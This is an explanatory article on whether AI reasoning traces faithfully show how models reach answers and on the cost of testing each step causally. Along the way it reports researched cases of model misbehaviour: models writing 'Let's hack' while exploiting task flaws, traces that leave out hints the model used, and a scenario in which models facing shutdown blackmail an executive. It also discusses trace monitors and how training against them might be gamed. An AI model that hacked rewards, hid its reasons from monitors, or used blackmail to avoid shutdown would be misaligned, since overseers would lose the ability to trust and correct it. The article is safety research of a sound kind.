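# The limits of checking every step of an AI model's reasoning: cost and incentives

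## What it means to check a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes while it works on a task, before or between its answers and actions. People first produced traces by adding "think step by step" to a question, which led the model to write a few sentences before it answered. Reasoning models, which several companies have released since 2024, write much longer traces without being asked, because their training favoured it. Developers, auditors and safety researchers read these traces to learn how a model reached an answer or what it was about to do. They disagree about how much they can rely on the traces for this.

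### How training produces long traces

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one training method in detail. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, started with a model that had only learned to continue text and trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a score called the reward determines which outputs become more likely. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model produced 16 outputs, each containing a trace followed by an answer. A simple program compared the answer with the known solution or ran the code against test cases, and correct outputs received a reward. Outputs that kept the reasoning inside designated tags received a second reward of equal weight. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

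This training favors outputs whose reward is above their group's mean. An output's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns one point. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes every token (a word or part of one) in the correct outputs more likely, including the tokens in the trace.

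DeepSeek did not reward length when it trained R1-Zero, but the model's traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Presumably longer traces, which included rechecking and changes of approach, ended in right answers more often and so became more common. R1-Zero's traces mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language and, late in training, a safety reward that covered both the trace and the answer. So R1, the standard example of training on final answers, was trained partly with rewards that depended on the trace.

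### Why people want to check them

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that checking traces can improve safety because they may contain what a model has learned to leave out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. Training pushes the visible answers to look helpful and harmless, but when only the answers are rewarded, it affects the trace only through the trace's contribution to the answer. Models that exploited flaws in their tasks have written lines like "Let's hack" in their traces. A monitor, a second model that reads traces and flags problems, can catch such a line in time for someone to block the action or look closer.

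Korbak and colleagues also argue from the architecture that some of the reasoning on hard tasks must appear in the trace. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves upward through a fixed number of layers for each token. It can return from the late layers to the early ones only through a token the model has written, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the trace. This doesn't guarantee that the trace contains all of the reasoning, or any of it for tasks the model can do without writing out steps.

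Other people want explanations, such as a doctor who wants to know what a model's diagnosis is based on, and the trace seems to provide one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and found that about a quarter treated the trace as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in fields where errors can hurt people, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

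### Three questions about one step

Take a question that Barez and colleagues use: what is the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm? A short trace for it has two steps. (A step is one unit of a trace, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, and whoever runs the test chooses where to cut.)

1. The hypotenuse is √(5² + 12²) = √169 = 13 cm.
2. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

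Checking this trace may mean verifying that each step is correct. Both steps are correct, and anyone with a calculator can confirm this without access to the model.

The checker may instead be looking for bad intent. This trace shows none, but suppose the second step were "the grading script only accepts 30, so I will output 30 and skip the working". A monitor should flag that trace even though the answer is still right and the statement about the script may be true.

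A tester may also want to know whether a step influenced the answer, which requires a causal check rather than just reading the trace. The tester changes or removes the step, lets the model continue from there, and sees whether the probability of the final answer changes. If it does, the step is influential. If the 5-12-13 triangle appeared many times in a model's training data, the model may well answer 30 whatever the first step contains. In that case, the step is correct and harmless but did not influence the answer.

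The three answers can also differ in real traces. Barez and colleagues retell a case in which a model gave the hypotenuse as 16, then wrote in a later step that it was adding "the hypotenuse length of 13", and so reached the right perimeter. The first step is false, but the answer evidently did not depend on it. In other cases, a false step decides the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues illustrate one of their tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* with the product 1×2×3×4×5. They change the result in the trace from 120 to 100, and the model answers 100.

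Saying that somebody has "verified" a model's reasoning therefore means little without specifying which question they checked. If a proof checker passes every line, or a monitor finds no suspicious sentence, we still don't know whether the written reasoning produced the model's answer or action.

### What faithfulness requires

Most people hope that a reasoning trace is faithful. Barez and colleagues define a faithful trace as one that meets three requirements. Its steps must be sound, meaning that they follow the standards of correct reasoning for their subject. The steps must also be causally relevant, so an assertion does not belong in the justification if reversing it leaves the answer unchanged. Finally, the trace must be complete, meaning that it discloses the relevant causes of the conclusion. Barez and colleagues do not require a complete trace to map one-to-one onto the computation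 inside the model, as long as it gives enough insight to understand or predict what the model does.

Soundness differs from the other criteria because a trace can fail it while accurately describing how the model reached its answer. This happens when a model makes a mistake, includes it in the trace and bases its answer on it. Most experiments leave soundness out and measure faithfulness in a narrower sense, as the degree to which a trace reports the factors that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues also use this narrower sense when they discuss remedies. It is more useful to an auditor, who can check correctness separately.

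Causal relevance is the requirement that experiments can test most directly, but a trace can meet it and still leave out the source of the answer. In the triangle example, suppose the prompt contains a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies it, so the second step and the answer both end in 32. Changing that step back to 30 may well change the answer to 30, in which case the step passes the causal test. But the 32 came from the hint, which does not appear in the trace. Someone could test every step this way and find that each one influences the answer without learning where the number came from, because the test applies only to what the model wrote down. Barez and colleagues accept this limit. In their view, a causal trace guarantees that the visible steps contributed to the answer, which is partial transparency and still better than a trace with no bearing on the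 decision.

A negative result can also be misleading. Models often have several internal routes to the same answer, and when a tester blocks one, another can take over. So the model may have used a step even if removing it doesn't change the answer.

### The evidence that created the demand

Two studies from 2023 started the worry that reasoning traces may be unfaithful, though both are now dated because they tested models that predate reasoning models. Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models picked up the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% when it pointed to a wrong option. According to Barez and colleagues, the traces justified the wrong options and never mentioned position. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that this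 design was observational, because Turpin and colleagues varied the prompts and left the traces alone. Lanham and colleagues changed the traces, cutting them short or planting mistakes in them. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The traces in this study averaged four sentences. Lanham and colleagues also had no independent view of the model's real process, and they say that without one nobody can know whether a trace is faithful to it.

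The most quoted figures come from a hint test that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran on reasoning models in 2025. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C or metadata that seems to contain the answer key. They counted only the runs in which the model switched to the hinted option, since the hint very probably caused the switch. The disclosure rate, which is the share of those runs in which the trace acknowledges the hint, was about 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

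These rates depend heavily on how they are measured. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young attributes the gap to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a judge that counted more responses as acknowledgment. Changing only the judge can change the rate considerably. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) classified the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways and found rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The kind of hint matters more. Models acknowledged a hint about stolen answer keys 79.4% of the time, but a false reminder of their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Quoting any single percentage as a model's faithfulness would therefore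 be a mistake.

A reader who sees only the final answer misses far more than one who also reads the trace, even if the trace is incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword count over 10,506 switched answers. The hint appeared in the trace but not in the visible answer in 55.4% of cases, and in the visible answer but not in the trace in 0.5%.

Researchers also disagree about what an undisclosed hint proves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to Barez and colleagues that a trace has to omit things because it compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so a missing hint may show only that the trace is incomplete. They sampled many traces for each question. With the professor hint, one small model mentioned the hint at least once within 16 attempts in close to 90% of cases. With metadata hints, extra attempts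 hardly helped. The distinction is fair, but it is of little help to an auditor, who usually has only one logged trace.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raises a more serious objection, which is that the original hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), its researchers replaced them with clues that required working out, such as a sum buried in a software change log. In 21,272 runs where the model needed the trace to use the clue, METR found three in which it plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. A detector that read the traces without seeing the clues caught 99.3% of clue use and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs that had no clue. METR had to write a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and its researchers worried that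 this made mentions more common. Even with a generous allowance for that, the result means that the 25% and 39% measure how often models report an influence they can use without written reasoning. Failure to report such influences matters less to someone who fears an elaborate plan of sabotage, but it is close to the worst case for the doctor, because a stray remark in a patient's file is one of them.

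### The call for causal validation

Based on the evidence they had in mid-2025, Barez and colleagues concluded that nobody should treat a trace as sufficient for interpretability without further verification, and that the field should develop methods of causal validation. They outline three approaches. A tester can omit or paraphrase steps that look critical and check whether the answer changes, though a reworded trace may be so unlike the model's own writing that this alone makes the model's behaviour unreliable. Developers can train a second model to distinguish traces that drove an answer from plausible ones that did not. Researchers can also find the network activations that correspond to a step and swap or suppress them.

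They concede that current interpretability tools often need extensive computing resources, may not scale well to larger models, and give results that even experts find hard to read, usually after the fact. Testing from the outside doesn't require examining the model's internals, but it does require running the model again for every altered step. This took little compute with the four-sentence traces of 2023, but a trace of several thousand tokens can hold hundreds of steps, and a company may collect millions of traces.

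The obvious response to doubtful traces is blanket verification, a causal check on every step of every trace. Anyone who proposes it has to say what it would cost and what it would teach the model. Developers can train on the results of the checks, and a model rewarded for passing may learn to write traces that pass. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will train models to mention hints rather than to report what actually influenced their answers.

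## How one step is tested for influence on the answer

Checking every step of every trace would mean repeating one test, so the results can be no better than that test. Researchers differ in how they cut the trace, what they change and whether they let the model continue afterwards, and two versions of the test can give opposite results for the same step.

### Cutting the trace and defining influence

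Many recent studies divide the reasoning into sentences. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several reasoning steps. It studies a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, whose traces for hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

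Language models choose each token partly at random, so a model that restarts many times from the same point will give a spread of answers. The tester therefore has to compare two distributions. Let q be the question, s₁ to sᵢ₋₁ the steps already written, sᵢ the step under test and s′ᵢ its replacement. The influence of sᵢ is the distance D between two distributions of the final answer A:

influence(sᵢ) = D[ P(A | q, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, s′ᵢ), P(A | q, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) ]

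The question and the earlier steps are the same on both sides, so any difference beyond chance comes from the change of step.

Bogdan and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much replacing a step changes the distribution of answers. For each possible answer, they divide its probability after the replacement by its probability with the original step, take the logarithm of that ratio, and multiply it by the probability after the replacement. They then add up the results. Suppose a model answers "19" in 80 of 100 runs with the original step and "20" in the rest, but after the replacement it answers "19" in 30 runs and "20" in 70. The divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If the replacement changes nothing, the divergence is zero. For a yes-or-no decision, the difference in probability is easier to read and also shows the direction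 of the effect.

Chance limits what such a comparison can detect. If each side has 100 runs and the answer appears in about half of them, two identical conditions will typically differ by about seven percentage points. A tester needs a gap of roughly 14 points in a single comparison to be fairly confident that it is real.

Under this definition, a step's influence also depends on what replaces it. Deleting a sentence, putting a false number in it and having the model write a different one are separate comparisons, and a step can affect the answer in one but not in another.

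### Corrupting a step or forcing an early answer

The oldest tests change a step by hand or with another model. Lanham and colleagues give an example in which 30% of an invented people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The original trace correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. A second model then changed 24% to 20% in one sentence of the trace. The tested model continued from there, got 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. Its answer changed, so it had evidently used the sentence.

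If the answer stays the same after an error is planted in a step, the conclusion is weaker than if it changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* that a model may correct the planted error in later steps. The tester then records no effect, even though the model took the step into account.

A tester can avoid this by not letting the model continue reasoning. In the early-answer test, the tester cuts the trace off after a step, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and records the model's answer. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at each sentence and measured how much the answers just before the sentence diverged from those just after it. The largest shifts came from sentences that carry out a calculation.

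Cutting a trace short also changes its form, which can itself affect the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026), which examines models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, reports that truncating the reasoning changed many decisions, but that this overstated how much the model depended on the content. To correct for this, the study compared truncated reasoning with neutral filler text. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning still moved decisions back toward those the model made with its full reasoning, so the content had a modest effect.

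A more basic weakness of forced answers is that they can miss the influence a sentence has through later steps. Bogdan and colleagues show this with a question about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first heads for 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13 of the trace, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which leads it to 19. If the tester forces an answer right after sentence 13, the model has not done the conversion yet, so the sentence looks useless.

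### Resampling from the step onward

The tester has to let the model finish in order to give such a sentence credit. Bogdan and colleagues did this in their resampling test. They removed sentence sᵢ, let the model write a replacement and continue to the end, and repeated this 100 times. They then compared the answers with those from 100 runs that kept sᵢ. Often the model wrote the same sentence again, which would make any sentence look unimportant. They therefore used a second model that turns sentences into vectors, and counted only the runs in which the new sentence was less similar to the original than the median pair of sentences in their data.

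By this measure, sentence 13 is the turning point of its trace, because the chance of a right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at 13. Across the 20 traces in the study, sentences that make a plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier idea had more influence than sentences that calculate, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking from forced answers. Once the model has decided to convert to decimal, it will probably do the arithmetic even if a tester removes one line of it. Forced answers measure what a step adds to the result at that moment, while resampling measures how the step affects the rest of the trace. An auditor who reports that a step "matters" should say which effect was measured.

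Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The choice makes sense, because if every run ends in the same answer, there is no variation for a sentence to affect. But their results describe problems on which the model's answers varied, and most of what a deployed model does may be more routine.

### Ideas that return after removal

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) extended resampling from mathematics to decisions. Their main argument is that a single trace is too little evidence for a causal claim, because it is one of many the model could have written. A sentence may come right before an outcome without contributing to it, and only other runs from the same point can show this. When a model evaluated job applications, the line "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect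 was tiny because the earlier text had already settled the decision.

In their largest experiment, Macar and colleagues used a scenario in which a model acts as an email assistant called Alex. The model reads in company emails that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight models and resampled every sentence 100 times. The traces contain lines such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

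In the basic resampling test, every category of sentence had roughly the same influence. One reason is that models repeat themselves. If a tester removes a plan, the model may write it again five sentences later and reach the same final decision. Macar and colleagues therefore measured resilience, the number of rounds of resampling it takes before an idea stops reappearing. They resampled from the removed sentence and looked for the closest match in the new text. If the match was close enough, they resampled again from there. Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than for any other category.

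Macar and colleagues then recomputed influence using only the runs in which the idea never came back. For survival statements, the divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003. In a yes-or-no decision near even odds, a divergence of 0.002 would be a shift of about three percentage points. Planning sentences had much more influence. The researchers conclude that the survival statements look more like rationalisations than causes, though they don't treat this as definitive evidence about what happens inside the models.

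The second measure is less rigorous because it keeps only runs in which an idea never reappears, and so selects on something that happens after the intervention. A run in which no blackmail plan ever appears is very likely to end without blackmail, whatever the reason, so some of the influence credited to planning sentences may come from the selection. The finding about survival statements is more reliable, since the same bias should inflate their influence too, yet their measured influence was still near zero.

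### Edits the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues also tested whether the source of the replacement text matters. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern, a pause or a similar thought into traces from the blackmail scenario and a related one about whistleblowing. These sentences were written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. Researchers call such edits off-policy, meaning that the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. For the on-policy version, Macar and colleagues sampled continuations from the model until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

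The off-policy sentences had unstable effects on the final decision, mostly close to zero. The resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. The same pattern appeared when the insertion points were random instead of the five most influential points in the trace.

The text around the insertions helps explain this. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones. But it changed its plan about equally often, after 64.7% and 67.4% respectively. So handwritten sentences usually redirected the next line or two, and much of the difference must have arisen later, when the model returned to its earlier plan.

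Older tests that used handwritten edits may have made a model seem to ignore its reasoning when it only ignored text that didn't fit. The finding doesn't hold for mathematics problems, where the model ignored only 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. Corrupting numbers in a calculation is therefore a more reliable test than writing a moral objection into a plan.

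### Influence spread over many steps

Hints that a trace doesn't mention pose another problem for one-step tests. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favours one of the wrong options. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised how often the model chose that option by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the trace, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace.

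The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence causing a jump. Part of the rise is unavoidable, because any trace that ends in option B will make B more likely as it nears its end. The gradual shape is still informative, and so is a difference in wording. With the hint, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often, so the model reconsidered less. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They see the trace as a real but biased line of thought, and think that looking for one sentence that is a lie may be the wrong way to find the bias.

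They found something similar in hiring decisions when they compared how a small model evaluated the same résumé under names that suggest a Black woman or a white man. In a regression on eight résumés, the kinds of sentences in the trace accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, with statistically significant results for five résumés. Traces almost never mention such a bias, but it shows up in which facts the model brings up, such as whether the candidate seems overqualified.

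Small effects are easy to miss. If each of 30 sentences moves the answer by two points, together they could move it by 60, but a test with 100 runs per side would not reliably detect any one of them. Someone could therefore test every step and find nothing, even though the hint had influenced the trace throughout.

### Patching the activations behind a step

All these tests change the text, but a tester with access to the model's internals can instead change the activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* with puzzles about invented names. The prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model has to follow a chain of two to six of them, stating each intermediate name as a numbered step.

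For each step, the researchers made a second version of the prompt in which one altered fact leads to a different name at that step. They ran the model on this version and saved the activations at the tokens where it wrote the different name. They then reran the original prompt and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the original name with the saved ones, leaving the text unchanged. Because they had built the puzzles, they knew which final answer the different name should lead to, and they counted a step as influential only if the model gave that answer. This criterion is stricter than checking whether the answer changed, since a clumsy intervention can produce a wrong answer simply by disrupting the model.

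Patching produced the predicted answer for 76.9% of steps in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Patching the same activations at random positions did so for 11.3%. Changing the name in the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps. They suggest that the model may be rereading a transcript that has become inconsistent. The share of influential steps in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell from 68.4% on puzzles with two links to 29.7% on puzzles with six.

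The gap between the two tests may be partly due to the weakness of the patch. Patching the underlying fact in the prompt, which should set an upper limit, produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases, less often than text edits did. A patch at one layer also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so later tokens can still pick up the original name from them. Still, the study shows that the two methods disagree about individual steps even in very simple puzzles. Whether they also disagree in mathematics, code or larger models is unknown.

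In another internal test, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to a sentence, so that later tokens could not draw on it directly, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (a mean of 0.20 over 20 traces), partly because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) describes a method that changes the model's parameters and measures the effect on its confidence in the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove internal features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after a trace. Their test applies to the trace as a whole, but they found that features that mattered to the answer did not always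 appear in the written reasoning, a problem that could also affect tests of single steps.

### Two steps that each look idle

A step can also look idle because another step does the same job. Consider the question "What is 20% of 50% of 80?" and a trace with two steps, adapted from an example in Zhao and colleagues:

1. Half of 80 is 40, and 20% of 40 is 8.
2. Another way: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and 0.1 × 80 = 8.

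Suppose a tester puts false numbers into one or both steps, forces an answer after the second, and gets these results:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Probability of answering 8 |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 98% |
| corrupted | intact | 96% |
| intact | corrupted | 97% |
| corrupted | corrupted | 5% |

Corrupting step 1 alone lowers the score by two points, and corrupting step 2 alone lowers it by one. By the usual test, neither step influenced the answer, but corrupting both lowers the score by 93 points. Testing every step individually misses this because each test leaves the other step in place. Testing pairs of steps would detect it, but would fail in the same way if a trace contained three routes to the answer.

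Long traces are full of such repetition. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports four kinds of intervention on single steps, including deletion. In the vast majority of cases, none had a meaningful effect, and the paper's explanation is that the model could recover the right answer from the remaining steps. Bogdan and colleagues concede that their method doesn't fully handle answers with several sufficient causes.

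The test can miss a step's influence in the same way when the model can reach the answer internally. If the model can work out 8 without writing anything, the last row of the table will also be close to 98%, and editing the text can't show whether the model had relied on the steps while they were correct. A null result shows only that this replacement, with the other steps in place, didn't shift the answer by more than the test could detect.

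### The True Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues designed a score to catch steps that a redundant context hides. They treat the step as a switch with two positions, the original s and a corrupted version s′, and operate it in two settings. In one, the earlier steps C are intact. In the other, the tester has corrupted their numbers too, giving C′. In each setting, they force an answer right after the step and record the probability of y\*, the answer the model gives after its full trace. The True Thinking Score is the average of the two effects:

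TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)| + |P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)| )

The first term measures whether the step is needed when the earlier steps are sound, and the second measures whether it is enough to produce the answer when they are not. For step 2 in the table, the first term is 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01 and the second is 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91, so the score is 0.46. With the first term alone, the step would have appeared to have almost no influence. Because the score uses absolute values, a harmful step counts as much as a helpful one, which is sensible if the question is whether the model used the step.

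The researchers corrupt a step by adding a random nonzero whole number between −3 and 3 to the numbers in it, which leaves its length and wording nearly unchanged. They delete steps that contain no numbers. Their tasks include three sets of competition mathematics problems (AMC, AIME and MATH) and a set of commonsense questions. For the commonsense questions, another model wrote subtle distortions of the reasoning. The paper's list of models has grown to eleven, ranging from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters.

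The most quoted result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. The mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues call the low-scoring steps "decorative". Some of them begin with a word like "Wait" and seem to verify the model's work. Zhao and colleagues found that about 12% of this model's self-checking steps scored below 0.005, as did 21% of a smaller model's. In one example, the model had already found that a length was about 4.14 inches, wrote that it would compute it more accurately, and got 4.14 again. Changing the numbers in that check had almost no effect on the model's confidence.

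The researchers also found some evidence that the score tracks a real difference inside the model. They took the average activations of high-scoring steps, subtracted those of steps with a score of zero, and added the difference to the activations of other steps to try to make the model use a step it would otherwise ignore. When a model had written a correct check but disregarded it and answered wrongly, this intervention recovered the right answer about 51% of the time at best.

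The 2.3% is a poor estimate of how much of a trace matters, because the formula limits the scores of some steps that matter. A step that the answer needs only in combination with earlier steps can score 1 in the first term but 0 in the second, so its total can't exceed 0.5. The same limit applies to a step that only offers an alternative route to the answer. To score above 0.7, a step must shift the answer substantially whether or not the earlier steps are sound, as a line that states the result might. The 6.4% of steps that score above 0.3 is a fairer count, though still a low one.

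Forcing an answer right after the step also brings back the problem with sentence 13. A plan that determines the next 30 sentences can get a low score because none of them exist yet, so an auditor who discarded every low-scoring step could discard the plan that produced the answer. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps tend to score higher, as expected if the score favours steps close to the result. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also corrupted steps and measured the loss of confidence, but they found that steps beyond the first 70–85% of a trace had little or even a negative effect. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so neither pattern is a safe rule for where to look. Zhao and colleagues describe their score as a probe that highlights representative steps, not as a definitive verdict.

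## What it costs to test every step

Resampling counts the work that follows from a plan as part of the plan's effect, but the model has to generate all of that work again on every run, often 100 times per step. The total computation depends on the length of the trace and on the smallest effect the tester wants to find.

### The price of resampling one trace

Take a trace of n steps with L tokens each, and K runs per step. To test the first step, the model has to write all n steps again. To test the second it writes n − 1 steps, and to test the last it writes one. These add up to n(n+1)/2 steps, so the whole test generates

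K · L · n(n+1)/2 tokens.

The original trace had n · L tokens, so testing every step takes K(n+1)/2 times as many tokens as the trace itself. The comparison runs, which keep step i and restart just after it, add almost no tokens because the tester needs the same runs to test step i + 1.

Suppose a trace has 200 steps of 50 tokens each, or 10,000 tokens in all. At $20 per million output tokens, generating it costs $0.20. Testing each step with 100 runs generates about 100 million tokens and costs about $2,000, roughly 10,000 times as much. A million such traces would cost $200,000 to produce and $2 billion to test.

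The number of tokens needed to test every step grows with the square of the number of steps, so long traces are much more expensive to test. A trace of 2,000 steps would cost $2 to generate and about $200,000 to test. By the same formula, testing one of the shorter traces that Bogdan and colleagues resampled takes about 30 million tokens. They tested only 20 traces, which was presumably affordable because a 14-billion-parameter model costs far less than the $20 per million tokens assumed here.

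That price is only illustrative, because an outside auditor often can't buy this test. Companies that sell access to reasoning models often hide the raw trace, or don't let customers edit a trace and have the model continue from the edit. The developer can run the test and pays for computing instead of the list price. If computing costs a tenth of the list price, the test costs about $200 per trace. Producing the trace also costs a tenth as much, so the test still costs about 10,000 times as much as the trace.

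The formula also gives a somewhat low estimate, because it leaves out the text the model has to read before each restart and assumes every run is usable. If a model writes the removed thought again half the time and the tester discards those runs, as Bogdan and colleagues did, the test needs twice as many runs. Resampling until an idea stops coming back, as Macar and colleagues did, adds more rounds.

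### How many runs a small effect needs

A hundred runs per step can reliably detect only large effects. Let p be the probability of the answer and δ the shift that the tester wants to detect. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift that is really there. The number of runs needed on each side is then approximately

K ≈ 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

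where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For an answer near 50% and a shift of five points, K is about 1,570. With 100 runs, the smallest shift that a tester can detect this reliably is about 20 points. An observed gap of 14 points is enough to count as significant, but a step whose true effect is 14 points will produce a gap that large only about half the time.

For the 200-step trace, the costs are as follows.

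| Aim, for an answer near 50% | Runs per step | Tokens generated | Cost at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 20-point shift | 100 | 100 million | $2,000 |
| Detect a 5-point shift | 1,570 | 1.6 billion | $31,600 |
| Detect a 5-point shift, corrected for 200 tests | 4,060 | 4.1 billion | $81,600 |
| Detect a 2-point shift | 9,810 | 9.9 billion | $197,000 |

A two-point shift may seem too small to matter, but many such shifts can add up, as when a hint gradually shapes a reasoning trace that never mentions it.

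Large effects are much cheaper to find. If a step moves the answer from 10% to 90%, ten runs per side will almost always show it, and ten runs for each of the 200 steps cost about $200. Nearly certain answers also need fewer runs because they vary less by chance. Detecting a drop from 95% to 90% takes about 430 runs per side. The high figures therefore apply mainly to an auditor who wants to rule out small influences, and much less to one looking for a single decisive step.

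The correction in the third row limits false alarms. If no step has any influence, 200 tests at the 5% level will still flag about ten. If ten steps each shift the answer by five points, a tester using 1,570 runs per step will find about eight of them but will also flag nine or ten of the other 190, so more than half of the flagged steps will have no effect. With 100 runs per step, the tester will find about one of the ten and get just as many false alarms. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the trace below 5%, but requires about 4,060 runs per step. Without a correction, testing a million traces of this length could produce ten million false alarms.

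### Steps that matter only together

Even perfect measurements of single steps would miss some influence, as in the earlier example of a trace with two routes to the same answer.

A tester who doesn't know where such cases are has to try combinations of steps. A trace of 200 steps has 19,900 pairs, about 1.3 million triples, and 2²⁰⁰ possible subsets, a number with 61 digits. When testing a pair, the tester also has to keep the rest of the trace fixed, because resampling from the earlier step would rewrite the later one.

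A tester can avoid trying every subset by skipping combinations of unrelated steps, or by deleting random groups of steps and fitting a statistical model to the results. The statistical approach works well if a few steps have most of the influence on the answer and their effects add up. But it relies on an assumption about how the steps combine, and the simplest one, that their effects add up, is false when two routes to an answer are interchangeable.

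### When a step is an action

Agents are models that act through tools, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or an email account. Their traces contain reasoning, tool calls and the results of those calls. Resampling a mathematics trace only costs money, but resampling an agent's trace may also mean repeating its actions.

Suppose an agent searches for flights, compares them, pays for one and emails the traveller. If a tester removes a step and reruns the trace from the search, prices may have changed, and the agent may choose another flight for that reason rather than because the step is missing. If the tester reruns it from just before the payment, 100 runs could produce 100 bookings and 100 emails.

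A tester can replay recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again, but only until the new run makes a call that isn't in the recording, and the runs that depart from the original are the informative ones. Copying the whole environment works for a folder of code but not for an airline's systems. Simulated tools avoid both problems, but the agent may behave differently if the simulation is unrealistic.

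*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) describes an audit that reruns an agent in this way. A second model rewrites a step so that it contradicts the original, for example by negating a premise or reversing cause and effect. The agent then regenerates every step after the altered one. A judge model scores how similar the new answer is to the old one. If the contradiction was strong and the answers are still nearly the same, the result counts as a violation.

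Khanzadeh tried this on an agent built on GPT-4o, altering only the first step of its reasoning. The violation rate was 96% for science questions and 92% for general knowledge, but 20% for mathematics. In one run, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still reached almost the same answer. The set-up describes 500 queries but the results discuss 30 traces, so each percentage may rest on only a few cases.

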